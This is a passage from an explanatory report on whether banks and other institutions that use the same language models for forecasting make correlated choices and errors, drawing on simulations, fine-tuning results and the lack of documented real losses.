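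The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues also suggests that institutions using the same model make less similar choices when they have different information. Each company chose from a random list of carriers. With two of the three suppliers' models, choices became much more concentrated once the lists grew beyond about ten of the twenty carriers. The researchers attribute this largely to the overlap between longer lists. With short lists, companies that used the same model often had different options. Banks with their own customer records may already have some of this protection, if those records affect their forecasts.

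Further training can add variety too. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while shifting weight towards their fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. This benefit could shrink if many institutions trained their models on the same public questions.

Good scaffolds clearly improve accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best ones are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. It also reports that asking a model to forecast as several different personalities brought little or no improvement. But a regulator would most like to know how closely two banks' errors match when they use the same model with their own data and scaffolds, and none of these results measure that.

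### Evidence of real losses

The evidence that shared language-model forecasts can do harm comes from tests and simulations. The freight and trading experiments involved no real companies or investors, and none of these studies documents a loss at an actual institution.

Such a loss could occur without anyone recognising its cause. Banks rarely disclose which language model contributed to a decision, and a bad forecast from a shared model looks much like any other bad forecast. To show that a shared model was responsible, investigators would need to know which version each bank used, what data the model received and what it predicted. Banks could keep these records now at little cost.
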